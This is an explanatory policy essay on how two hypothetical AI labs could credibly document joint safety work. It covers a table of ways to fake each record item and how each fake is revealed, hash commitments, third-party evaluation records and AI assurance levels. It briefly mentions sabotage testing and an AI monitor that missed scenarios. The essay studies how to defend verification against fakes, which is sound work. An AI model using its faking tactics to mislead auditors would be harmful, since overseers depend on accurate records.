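Alder and Birch could cover the essentials in two or three pages. The table lists seven items and the easiest way to fake each.

| Item | Example | How labs could fake it | What would reveal the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and dates | "We tested two models for sabotage between 3 March and 30 April" | Define the project afterwards to fit work each lab had already done alone | A plan that the labs gave to an outsider before they started |
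| Named leads | One researcher at each lab who answers for the work | Name executives who took no part | Separate interviews about the same meeting or failed test |
| What each lab gave the other | 400 test scenarios from Alder, and the results from Birch | Count material that was already public | File lists and transfer logs from both labs |
| Resources spent | Six people for eight weeks, and $200,000 of computing | Relabel work that each lab had already budgeted for | Staff and computing records from before and during the project |
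| An output | A paper, dataset or tool with a statement of who did what | Let one lab do everything and add the other's names | Dated drafts, and authors who dispute the statement |
| A change because of the work | "Birch replaced its monitor on 12 May because it had missed 30 of the scenarios" | Credit the project with a change that Birch had already planned | Birch's plans from before it saw the results |
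| A named outsider who has seen the rest | An evaluator, with a description of its access | Pick a friendly evaluator, or show it very little | Its contract, its funding and a list of the requests the labs refused |

The first six items correspond roughly to the four levels of claim, from contact to effect. Labs that claim only to have exchanged test scenarios don't need to show a change, but they should describe the work as an exchange.

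Publishing the resources a project used helps show whether it was serious. Six people working for eight weeks do 48 weeks of work, nearly a year for one person. If the labs report two people working for three days, outsiders can still believe them but will know not to expect much. Labs that don't want competitors to see exact figures could give ranges.

Labs seldom publish the sixth item, a change made because of the work, even when outsiders have found serious problems. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate response and attributing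 it to the finding.

That leaves 25 findings with a documented response, though the labs may have fixed some of the other 154 without saying so. If they acted on half of the 179, they documented only about 28 percent of their changes. On that assumption, a missing example should multiply the odds that a change took place by about 0.72, which is fairly weak evidence against it. A documented example is much more informative because it is so unusual, and because the lab has to admit that its earlier safeguard was not good enough.

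The named outsider is useful only to the extent that it is independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. It calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also considers how to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, by pooling money and allocating it to qualified organisations. Alder and Birch could do this on a small scale by paying a third party to choose their evaluator.

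A regulator would be harder for the labs to choose or dismiss. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI and run its own tests on their models, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Lena argues that developers still don't have to disclose some of their most important decisions, such as when to stop testing. A joint effort would have to influence those decisions to make anyone safer. The Commission's powers also concern compliance with European law, so a voluntary project between two labs might fall outside them.

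### How to vouch for secret work later

Sometimes the labs can't publish the details yet, for example because attackers could exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. They can still prove later that they had a particular document on a particular date, by publishing a hash of it now. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file. For Alder and Birch, the process would go like this:

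1. They write one file containing all seven items of the record, including the secret details.
2. They add a long random number to the file. Without it, someone could guess the contents of a short file, calculate the hash of each guess and see which one matched.
3. Each lab runs the file through the same formula, such as SHA3-512, which always gives a string of 128 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to write a different file with the same string.
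4. Both labs sign the string with their digital keys and publish it on the same day. An outside organisation records the date.
5. They say when they will release the file, or what has to happen first.
6. When they release it, anyone can run the formula and check that the result matches the published string.

The labs could also hash each part of the record separately, with its own random number. They could then release the dates and names after six months and keep the technical details secret for longer.

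Anthropic already uses this method for software flaws. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* in April, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the paper could not describe most of them. The researchers published hashes of some of the reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the affected party. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Anthropic adds information about each flaw in stages and names the software only when the disclosure period ends.

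Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash does not show what is in the files, which "could be empty". After the release, outsiders know only that the labs have not altered the document since they published the hash. Alder and Birch could have written a fictional account in March and released it unchanged in September. A developer can test whether a report of a software flaw is right, and by November developers had fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported. An account of two labs working together needs a different check, such as interviews with the people it names.

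The date can also mislead. Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Outsiders should rely only on the day the hash first became visible outside the lab. The file must have been finished by then, but the work could have been done at any time before.

Two signatures stop Birch from later denying that it endorsed the string, but they don't show that Birch did any of the work or even read the file. Labs could also publish hashes of ten different accounts and release only the one that turned out best. Anthropic's ledger guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries on the list and marking them as such. Alder and Birch could number their hashes and promise to account for every one.

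Until the labs release the file, then, the hash should hardly change anyone's odds that the project is real. It mainly helps by making silence more informative. Suppose labs with a real project would meet their own release deadline 95 percent of the time, and labs with a hollow one only 40 percent, because the people named in a false account might dispute it. A missed deadline would then multiply the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or one twelfth, compared with one third for the silent year.

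The joint statement on cryptography contains no hash, although Anthropic had been publishing hashes for eight months. A hash dated 5 December would have shown that the files existed by then, without revealing the methods or discovery dates that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding. If someone else publishes the same weaknesses in 2027, the labs will need the government to confirm that they found them first. They may have given the NSA hashes or the full reports.

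A hash also depends on cryptography, so it may be unreliable when the secret is a weakness in cryptography. SHA-3 would still have been a reasonable choice, because the labs say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use functions from the SHA-3 family.

### How existing templates compare

Several organisations have proposed what evaluators should disclose about a test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes disclosing enough for readers to interpret the results, judge the test's quality and limits, and repeat it where possible. UK AISI describes the Canadian proposal as a case for maximum transparency, with "selective disclosure" for dangerous details such as biological data or jailbreak methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that accompany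 new models. For some criteria, a developer can make one statement about a group of tests instead of repeating it for each.

These templates would help Alder and Birch describe their output, and a joint record could stay short by borrowing the idea of a general statement. But the templates concern the quality of a test, and a test can be excellent even if one lab did all the work. A joint record also has to show what each lab contributed and what changed as a result.

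Other frameworks cover more than a single test. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried their framework on cases that included a public agency's resource allocation tool, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early evidence that different organisations can use the framework. That is encouraging for audits of ordinary AI systems, but each of those systems has one owner who can open all the records.

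The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are the closest match for the seven items. The costs in the table below are their rough estimates, and the last column applies the levels to Alder and Birch.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What an auditor could say about the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | The test exists and works as described, but the auditor largely takes the labs' word for who made it |
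| 2, moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Logs, decision records and interviews support the labs' account, though the auditor sees only samples |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The auditor can examine any record and would probably notice a project that existed only on paper |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The auditor can rule out even a determined deception |

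Level 2 would be enough for most claims of joint work. At that level, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see records of how a company allocates its computing power, samples of its testing logs, and the documents behind its release decisions. The first would help confirm the resources, the second the exchange, and the third the change. Auditors would also interview staff from safety, security, policy and product teams. They would have more access than OpenAI's embedded evaluators get.

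Levels 1 and 2 would not reliably catch labs that set out to deceive. Even at level 3, auditors could miss a very sophisticated deception in which several parties colluded, and two labs that invented a project together would be colluding. But labs are probably much more likely to exaggerate a small project than to forge months of records for an imaginary one. Level 2 is better suited to catching exaggeration than invention, because it can expose gaps between what a company says and what it does.

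Alder and Birch would each have to open their records, preferably to the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that companies sharing an auditor may worry about information leaking between them. They also describe a method from company mergers that could help: a "clean team" that sees confidential information but takes no part in the business decisions that information could influence. Such a team could compare Alder's list of what it sent with Birch's list of what it received, and publish only whether the two matched.

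An audit finding about a past event also stays valid longer than one about a model. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the system or the company changes in an important way. A finding that two labs ran 400 tests together in April would stay true, while a claim that they still warn each other about new dangers would need regular checks.

Two full audits at level 2 would cost at least $2 million on these estimates. An audit limited to one joint project should be much cheaper, because the estimates cover far more of a company's safety work. Alder and Birch could also write up the first six items themselves in a few days, and pay an auditor only to check the parts they had to keep secret.
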